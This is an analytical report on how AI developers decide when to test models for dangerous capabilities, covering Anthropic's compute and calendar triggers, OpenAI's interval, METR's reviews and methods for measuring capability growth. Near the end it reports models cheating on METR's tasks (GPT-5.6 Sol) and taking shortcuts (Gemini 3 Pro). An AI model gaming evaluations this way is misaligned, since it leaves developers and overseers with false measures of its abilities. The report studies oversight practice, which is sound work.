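The six-month condition covers improvements that the compute measure misses. Anthropic said it counted these in calendar time because it had no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. These improvements can be large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes reasoning advances that unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed, and gives them as a reason the company could release better models more often. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements contributed a factor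 of 3 a year. At that rate, six months of enhancements amount to about 1.7x, compared with 1.3x under the three-month rule in version 1.0.

Once a model qualified, Anthropic had to assess whether it was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, barring surprising advances in post-training techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The assessment included mapping the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm. Staff also had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and explain the results. They had to try to draw out those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them.

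Finally, they had to estimate informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of tests began. These forecasts were needed to judge headroom, because even if a model is well below a threshold on the day of the test, the assessment has to remain valid until the next one, when effective compute could be up to four times higher. Anthropic acknowledged that both estimates were open research questions and hoped to make them reliable enough for judging risk. It aimed to finish the assessment and the decision that followed within about a month of the trigger.

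Staff then wrote a Capability Report, which had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. If they chose to release the model, they had to send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. If Anthropic could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by applying the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and checking that the model did not need those of the next level. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to rule out a danger for a substantial period, even though its models had not been shown to be close to it.

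The affirmative case replaced the pre-specified tests of version 1.0. Anthropic argued that such tests can miss new risks or go off too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are fair points, and putting the burden of proof on the developer is stricter than waiting for a model to pass a dangerous-capability test. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer compare a score with a threshold fixed in advance. A numerical trigger determines when the assessment happens, but two executives at Anthropic, which wants to release the model, decide the result.

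### When a model is just below the threshold

Testing only after a fourfold increase in effective compute is safe only if the model would need more than a fourfold increase to reach a capability threshold. Suppose a comprehensive assessment finds a model just short of a threshold, and staff think that doubling its effective compute would carry it over. Under the default rule, Anthropic could keep training until it reached 4x before it had to test again. The new model would then have twice the effective compute that staff thought was enough to cross the threshold.

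In another footnote, Anthropic says that if an assessment shows a model is "just barely" below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase, for example to 1.5x, until the ASL-3 measures are in place. The trigger can then depend on how far the model is below the threshold as well as on growth, whereas a fixed multiple depends only on growth. But the officer may leave the default in place, and to choose a sensible limit he would need to know the model's distance from the threshold in effective compute, which Anthropic had by then admitted it could not estimate with confidence.

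Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model required the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company promised not to train another model of comparable or greater ability, which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. It would compare the two models during pretraining and pause if the new one matched the existing one. This is simpler than the fourfold trigger because the developer only has to determine which model is more capable and can largely avoid extrapolating along the curve.

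### The 6x buffer in version 1.0

The first version of the policy measured both its sixfold safety buffer and its fourfold testing trigger in effective compute, so they can be compared directly. In the worst case, a model is tested just before it would set off the alarm, at one-sixth of the dangerous level. Training continues, and the next test comes when effective compute has quadrupled, to two-thirds of the dangerous level. That leaves room for effective compute to grow by another factor of 1.5 while staff carry out the tests, whereas a fourfold buffer would have left none.

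Besides testing every three months, Anthropic promised to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run. It expected that more dangerous levels might justify testing at shorter intervals, such as every twofold increase in effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for fast progress in elicitation.

In 2023, an alarm had firmer consequences than a "notably more capable" finding did later. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. If the analysis showed that the test had triggered too early, with more than a 6x buffer remaining, Anthropic would design new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access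 to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the 6x figure and relied on the informal forecasts instead. The trigger looks the same in both versions but provides less assurance in 2.0. A fourfold interval guarantees a test before the dangerous level when the size of the buffer is known and the measurements are right. Without a known buffer, it only ensures another test after a certain amount of growth.

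### OpenAI's twofold interval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a draft dated 18 December, set a shorter interval. OpenAI planned to run tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. That included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so if effective compute doubled at a steady rate, OpenAI would test twice as often as Anthropic under the compute rule alone.

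Anthropic used a buffer, while OpenAI planned to rely on forecasts. OpenAI noted that many safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to prepare, and it promised to research how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. A dedicated team would report every month to the company's leadership, its board and an internal safety group. A forecast could also lead OpenAI to act before any model reached the forecast level. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model. They revise their estimates and now expect a model still in training to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI would then halt that model's training until it had measures to reduce the risk.

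Effective compute has not grown when that discovery is made, so a pure compute trigger would miss it. The provision for breakthroughs would probably catch it, but only if someone recognises it as a breakthrough. The twofold rule needs less judgement but more testing, and Anthropic's experience with three-month deadlines suggests that the quality of the tests could suffer.

### How long a fourfold increase takes

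If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln K ÷ ln g months to grow by a factor of K, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to the three companies' intervals at three growth rates. The middle rate, 35x a year, is Anthropic's rough estimate of the average from 2018 to 2024. The other two, 9x and 81x, are for comparison. Each interval takes half as long at 81x as at 9x, because one year of growth at 81x equals two years at 9x.

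| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to grow 2x | Months to grow 4x | Months to grow 6x | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 3x |
| 35x | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 5.9x |
| 81x | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9x |

If a test is triggered each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, tests come closer together as progress speeds up. When growth rises from 9x to 81x a year, which is a doubling of pace on a log scale, the time between fourfold triggers halves from 7.6 months to 3.8. A fixed calendar interval would instead allow more growth between tests. With a test every six months, effective compute would grow 3x between tests at the slower rate and 9x at the faster one, enough to exceed a 6x buffer.

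Anthropic used both a compute interval (fourfold growth) and a calendar interval (six months), and the growth rate of effective compute determines which comes first. Fourfold growth in six months equals 16x a year, so the compute trigger comes first only if growth is faster than that. Under the three-month rule of version 1.0, growth would have had to exceed 256x a year, so on any plausible steady trend the calendar would have set the date of every test. The compute trigger was still useful for sudden jumps, since one large training run can add several months' worth of growth at once. Anthropic made the compute trigger more important by lengthening the calendar interval to six months.

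The 35x estimate probably overstates how often the trigger would go off under version 2.2. Anthropic got it by multiplying three annual growth factors: 4.2x from training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training enhancements. The fourfold condition compares pretrained models, while the six-month rule covers post-training gains. Without those gains, effective compute grows about 12x a year, and a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months. At that rate, the six-month condition would usually have been met slightly before the fourfold one.

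Testing more often does not give a developer more time to respond. A 6x buffer lasts 9.8 months at the slowest rate in the table and 4.9 at the fastest, assuming the developer spots the model on the day it enters the buffer. If safeguards take nine months to build, the buffer would have to be about 5x at the slow rate, 14x at Anthropic's estimate and 27x at the fast rate. Version 1.0 could use a smaller buffer because Anthropic had promised to stop training when the buffer ran out. A developer that intends to keep training has to widen the buffer as progress speeds up, so it needs to measure the rate of progress.

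## Why are compute-based triggers hard to use, and what stands in their place?

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had not followed the letter of its rules. It had finished a round of tests three days late, left out some elicitation techniques, and not established the 6x safety buffer in one domain. Staff had also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with ones they considered better, which on one reading required amending the policy.

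Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. Better planning could fix every lapse except the missing buffer, because Anthropic had no way to predict a buffer's size with confidence. The fourfold trigger guaranteed a timely test only if the alarm went off while a model was still more than fourfold growth away from the capability threshold, and Anthropic couldn't show that this would happen. It acknowledged that it might later need quantitative predictions.

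The review also illustrates an advantage of exact rules, since a three-day delay could not be identified if a company had only promised to test "regularly", as Google DeepMind did from 2025.

### From three months to six

Anthropic published a new version of the policy with the review. It kept the fourfold trigger, doubled the calendar interval to six months and dropped the 6x figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the changelog entry explaining that the three-month deadline had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods. This concern is sensible because a test that misses an ability gives false reassurance until at least the next round.

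Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days and then lengthened the interval between tests by three months. That seems out of proportion to the delay, although the changelog suggests that the late tests were a symptom of a wider strain on the teams. A stronger objection is that longer gaps between tests call for a larger buffer, yet Anthropic stopped stating its buffer in the same document that lengthened the gap. At Anthropic's own rough estimate of 35x growth a year, effective compute rises 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six. The fourfold trigger was meant to catch a model before it grew that much, so a lot depended on whether the trigger measured the right things.

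### What a pretraining measure leaves out

Under version 2.2, Anthropic compared pretrained models. Several kinds of improvement come after pretraining, so the fourfold condition could not register them:

- fine-tuning on a narrow task;
- tools and scaffolding, which more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's result on one coding test;
- reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success;
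- run-time compute, which a developer spends when the model is in use, for example by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts.

Suppose a developer pretrains one model, spends the next year improving it with reinforcement learning, and releases three products, each much better than the last. Effective compute has not grown under the version 2.2 measure, because all three products share the same pretrained model. Only the six-month condition would make the developer test again.

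*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos et al., 2023) estimates such gains in terms of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a tool raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and the model would have needed five times the training compute to score 50 without the tool, the gain is 5x. The estimates are based on published results, not new experiments. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5x on the relevant benchmark, and some had gains above 20x. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

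A single technique that gives a 5x gain exceeds a fourfold trigger, and one that gives a 20x gain would take a model past a 6x buffer. These figures are outdated because they describe the models and methods of 2023, and each applies only to the task it was measured on. For example, a web browser helps a model look up facts but does little for its arithmetic. A developer also cannot just multiply the gains from several techniques, because two of them may fix the same weakness.

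Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a later example, set off the CBRN alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Its parallel reasoning may explain only part of this, because the model also differed in other ways. In later cyber tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode brought no apparent gain. A developer therefore can't correct for run-time compute by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

Anthropic's fourfold and six-month conditions also left a gap, because a model just short of both needed no full assessment. Anthropic informally estimates that six months of post-training adds a factor of about 1.7, so such a model could have improved by almost 6.9x in total (4 times the unrounded factor).

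By 2026, training compute had become a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent eleven weeks investigating the company's internal research that year. It found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A developer that counted only the operations in its training runs would have kept testing at the old intervals despite the faster progress. Effective compute would have done better because it includes gains from better methods, but Anthropic's definition would have captured only the gains that appeared in pretraining.

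A count of training compute also omits the compute researchers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling a company's research compute while keeping labour constant speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. The exponents are assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. More experiments lead to better methods, which can improve a model even if its training run is no larger than the last one.

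### How fast do training methods improve?

A developer could avoid some of these problems by calculating effective compute as the growth in training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. But it would then need to know how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8x improvement a year, the figure Anthropic used in its estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3x down to 1.8x a year. A later estimate is about 6x a year, with a very wide interval. Estimates of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls, run from 16x to 60x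 a year.

Suppose a developer finishes a model five months after its last full assessment, using twice the training compute. The table shows how much effective compute has grown under each estimate. The last column shows how long a fourfold increase takes if training compute also grows 4.2x a year, as Anthropic assumed.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute of the new model | Fourfold trigger reached? | Months between fourfold triggers |
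|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.2x | No | 6.6 |
| 6x | 4.2x | Yes | 5.2 |
| 16x | 6.3x | Yes | 4.0 |
| 60x | 11x | Yes | 3.0 |

The developer can skip the assessment at 3x a year, but at 60x the same model is far past the trigger and also past a 6x buffer. The two highest rates probably exaggerate the problem for a company at the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of better models. But whether this model gets a full assessment depends even on the choice between 3x and 6x, and the uncertainty around either figure is larger than the difference between them.

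Anthropic avoided this calculation by basing its trigger on performance. That moves the uncertainty into the fitted curve, where a small error in the slope has a similar effect.

### What the version 3 policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the fourfold rule on 24 February 2026. Neither its section on the scope and timing of assessments nor its section on what they must contain has a compute trigger. The same is true of version 3.4, in force since 8 July. On 6 November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) still described the July policy as the latest.

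Effective compute once determined when Anthropic tested a model. It still appears in a footnote to version 3.4, where Anthropic uses it to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If the normal yearly gain is 3x from compute and 3x from better algorithms, or 9x in total, twice that rate would be about 81x a year.

Anthropic had already been moving away from measured cut-offs. Two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The report no longer depends on a close call about the threshold, but someone still has to decide which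 models are "clearly" more capable.

Under version 3, the main assessment is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes its models' dangers, its safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and does not tie it to model releases. Between reports, some models need a separate published analysis, which the policy calls an off-cycle update. The table compares the first and July wordings of these rules.

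| | Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date the Risk Report describes | Its publication date | A "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication |
| Internal models in the Risk Report | Those that could pose significant risks beyond the public models | Those that could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above models in an earlier Risk Report |
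| Off-cycle update for a public model | On release, if it is significantly more capable than the models in the latest Risk Report | On release, if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public |
| Off-cycle update for an internal model | Within 30 days of deciding that it meets the test for inclusion in a Risk Report | Within 30 days of deciding that its misalignment or automated-research risks could significantly exceed those of every model analysed in public |

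Both versions also require a Risk Report to include any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The coverage date involves the same trade-off as in October 2024. Anthropic wanted its reports to be thorough without having to add very recent developments at short notice. As a result, a public model released the day after the coverage date could go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report, because the current report comes out 30 days after that date and the next one six months later. The model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a release, may provide some of the missing information in the meantime.

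Anthropic has also changed the baseline for comparison. To trigger an off-cycle update, a model must now stand out from every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a system card, rather than only from those in the latest Risk Report. A series of modest improvements could therefore pass without an off-cycle update, although the baseline moves only when Anthropic publishes some analysis of the newer model. The remaining protection depends on how thorough that analysis is, and a system card may be less thorough than a Risk Report, which Anthropic says it holds to a higher standard.

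For internal models, the 30 days run from Anthropic's decision that the model could pose significantly greater risks, not from the day staff start using it, and Anthropic has no deadline for making that decision. Under version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research count, so an internal model that had become much better at designing biological weapons would not need an update for that reason alone. This is reasonable while only Anthropic's staff can use the model, but less reasonable if somebody steals it.

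Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an informal forecast of how a model would perform when the next tests began. The current policy doesn't require one in a Risk Report. Anthropic must describe its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks, and review past decisions to use riskier models internally between reports. Staff may still forecast, but a report can meet the requirements without an estimate of how long its conclusions will hold.

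The commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy relies on flexibility and on Anthropic's promise to make a "strong argument", and therefore on trust. This fairly describes the off-cycle rules, which depend on the word "significantly" and let Anthropic interpret it. It is less fair to the regular schedule, since anyone can compare the publication dates of two Risk Reports.

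### Checking a number and checking a judgement

A person using judgement can respond to evidence that a fixed measure would miss. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI accelerating AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A rule that waits for a finished model to reach 4x could not have led to that conclusion. The off-cycle rules don't clearly cover it either, because both start from an individual model, and the evidence here was the whole company's pace.

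Outsiders have had trouble checking such judgements, even with unusual access. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are known to answer such questions inaccurately.

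The next disagreement was closer. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

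That review appeared on 5 November, just over sixteen weeks after the date it describes. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. An outside review this slow can improve the next Risk Report but comes too late to correct decisions about the models it covers.

The public also can't repeat METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR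 had raised. His argument is serious, and it applies to any honest account of what is driving progress.

The policy also does not guarantee an outside review when one would be most useful, which is when there is a dispute over whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold. Version 3.4 requires a review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is past that threshold. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, a power it gained in version 3.2, and Anthropic can invite one, as it did with METR.

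A compute trigger would not have made all this public. To verify a claim that effective compute had grown by 3.5x, an outsider would need the new model's results on the test data and the curve fitted to earlier models, and Anthropic would have similar reasons to withhold them. A compute trigger does help auditors and employees who have access, because they can recalculate the growth and check whether it exceeds 4x. When the rule is "significantly more capable", even a reviewer who has seen everything may only be able to say that the company's answer is debatable.

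A developer could combine a numerical trigger with staff judgment and a calendar deadline. The trigger would be measured on finished models with their usual tools, and it could require an assessment but never excuse one. Staff could still order an assessment earlier, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the deadline would still apply. The developer would run some unnecessary tests if the threshold was too low, but would be no worse off than under the present rules if it was too high, provided that nobody treated a model's being below the threshold as evidence of safety.

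## How can the speed of capability growth be measured?

A growth-rate alarm needs a scale on which equal steps represent comparable improvements. The percentage score on a single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) is not such a scale. Models score close to 0% while the benchmark is much too hard for them and close to 100% once it is much too easy, so most of the change in score happens in between.

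Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Methodology* that the benchmarks ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) are equally difficult, but that scores on ARC-AGI rise more steeply as models improve. The table uses these estimates to calculate the expected scores of five hypothetical models, each 10 points more capable than the last on Epoch's scale.

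| Capability | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|
| 125.4 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 135.4 | 11% | 31% |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 155.4 | 89% | 69% |
| 165.4 | 98.5% | 83% |

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see a gain of 9 percentage points, then two gains of 39, then another of 9. The rate of progress would seem to quadruple and later fall back, although each model improved on the last by the same amount.

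Small errors in a score also matter more near the ends of a benchmark's range. On ARC-AGI, going from 49% to 51% takes about 0.4 points of capability, while going from 97% to 99% takes more than 5. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a toy model, where the uncertainty in a new AI model's capability grows from 0.75 points to 4 if the AI model scores 95%.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

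The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

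where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, and e^(−0.97) is 0.38, so the model should score 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% there.

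Epoch starts with only the scores and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. An old model and a new one may never have been tested on the same benchmark, but they can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

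The formula contains no release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. But a 10-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, which is necessary for measuring a growth rate.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase as going from 85 to 100. Scores often show clearly which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. This is a serious problem for measuring acceleration, because growth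 that is steady on one scale can accelerate on another. For example, if the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two and then to four, growth is speeding up in hours but steady in doublings.

The best evidence that the spacing of Epoch's capability estimates is meaningful is that they predict METR's time horizon, a separate measure based on how long tasks take people. When Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their estimates and the logarithm of the time horizon, it explained 85% of the variation. The median was 62% when they did the same with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The two measures could still share a flaw, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The critic suggests that such a shared artefact could explain why both measures appeared to speed up in 2024.

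A single capability score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four separate skills, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent tests that are trivial for people and hard for AI. A model could improve quickly in the skills relevant to a developer's biological-weapons threshold while its general score rose at the usual rate. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber partly address this problem.

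### Did growth speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* takes the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025 and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit puts the break on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. These ranges are wide because only 17 models set a new record over the period. Two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the statistical criterion. Epoch did not test a smooth curve in that analysis, so the results support a speed-up more strongly than a sudden change in April 2024.

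The break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In a later analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each kind of model. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, 2.3 times the rate of the best non-reasoning models, which improved by 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025.

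Since the change in 2024, growth has been close to steady. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.0. But starting the earlier period with o1, released three months after o1-mini, lowers the earlier rate to 11.5 and raises the ratio to 1.3. Anthropic's slope ratio, which it calculates on its own version of the index, depends on the same kind of choice. A developer that picks the baseline after seeing the results can determine whether the alarm goes off, so it should fix the baseline in advance.

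One new model's score is weak evidence about the trend. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score is 6.4 points wide, which equals five and a half months of growth at the recent rate. The choice of benchmarks also adds uncertainty. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis from May 2026, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would score 160.4 on Epoch's index, about a month ahead of the trend. Replacing one flawed benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, about two months ahead.

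The dates can mislead too. That analysis dated Mythos Preview from its announcement and every other model from its general release, which makes it look early. A developer can avoid this problem by dating its models from the end of training, but outsiders usually have to use release dates. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by filling in values for the days between releases, and its main conclusions held.

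In that report, Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several curves fitted each of the three well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so they are weak evidence that progress in skills such as laboratory troubleshooting has sped up by the same amount.

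Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth to test how soon their method could detect it from benchmark scores alone. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. In simulations with no speedup, however, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one in ten periods contained a real doubling and the method caught all of them, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag cases for investigation. On the historical data, it gave a ratio of 1.95 for the 2024 speedup, just below the 2.0 they had set as the threshold for detection.

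### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, published in 2025, it defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Most of the tasks involve software engineering or AI research. METR times people doing a task or estimates how long they would take, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results:

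chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls each time task length doubles. Epoch uses the same curve but estimates difficulty from the models' scores instead of from human time.

If H is two hours and β is 0.6 (both invented values), the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, 65% for a one-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 24 minutes. These task lengths are not the model's own working time, since it may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

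METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for each record-setting model and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In a simplified example with just two models, METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon rose 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings, in the 273 days between their releases, so the doubling time was 113 days.

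The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 32 to 106. Combining the ends of these intervals gives doubling times from 60 to 400 days. This range overstates the uncertainty, because both models took the same tasks and some errors would affect them in the same way, but it shows why METR fits a line through many models instead of comparing two.

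The doubling time also depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The table shows METR's results for its old set of 170 tasks and its new set of 228, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9x |
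| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

For the longest period, METR combined the new results with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A window that starts in 2024 gives a shorter doubling time, as it should if growth sped up that year, but it also contains fewer models. METR's first hint of a speedup rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. That post accepts the faster pace but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' computing and can no longer grow so quickly.

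The measured speed depends on the tasks used as much as on the dates covered. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR changed its tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so they track a slightly different trend. A change of tasks alone could therefore set off a growth-rate alarm. When a developer changes its tests, it needs to rerun the older models on the new tests before comparing speeds. METR retested 14 of its 33 models, but could not retest some of the others because their makers had withdrawn them.

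*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* describes another correction, which METR made in March 2026. Fixing a modelling error cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of growth at the recent rates. But a correction has a larger effect on the slope when it affects only the newest models. If this one lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the 113-day doubling time in the example would become 130 days.

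Cheating can have a far larger effect than either change. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The top of that range is 4.6 doublings above the bottom, or 13 to 20 months of growth. METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting cheating as failure could hide a real ability, as Google DeepMind's experts suspected with Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. A developer that calculated its growth rate from this model could report very different speeds depending on the scoring rule, so it would have to publish the rule with the result.

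### Cyber capability doubles faster in each estimate

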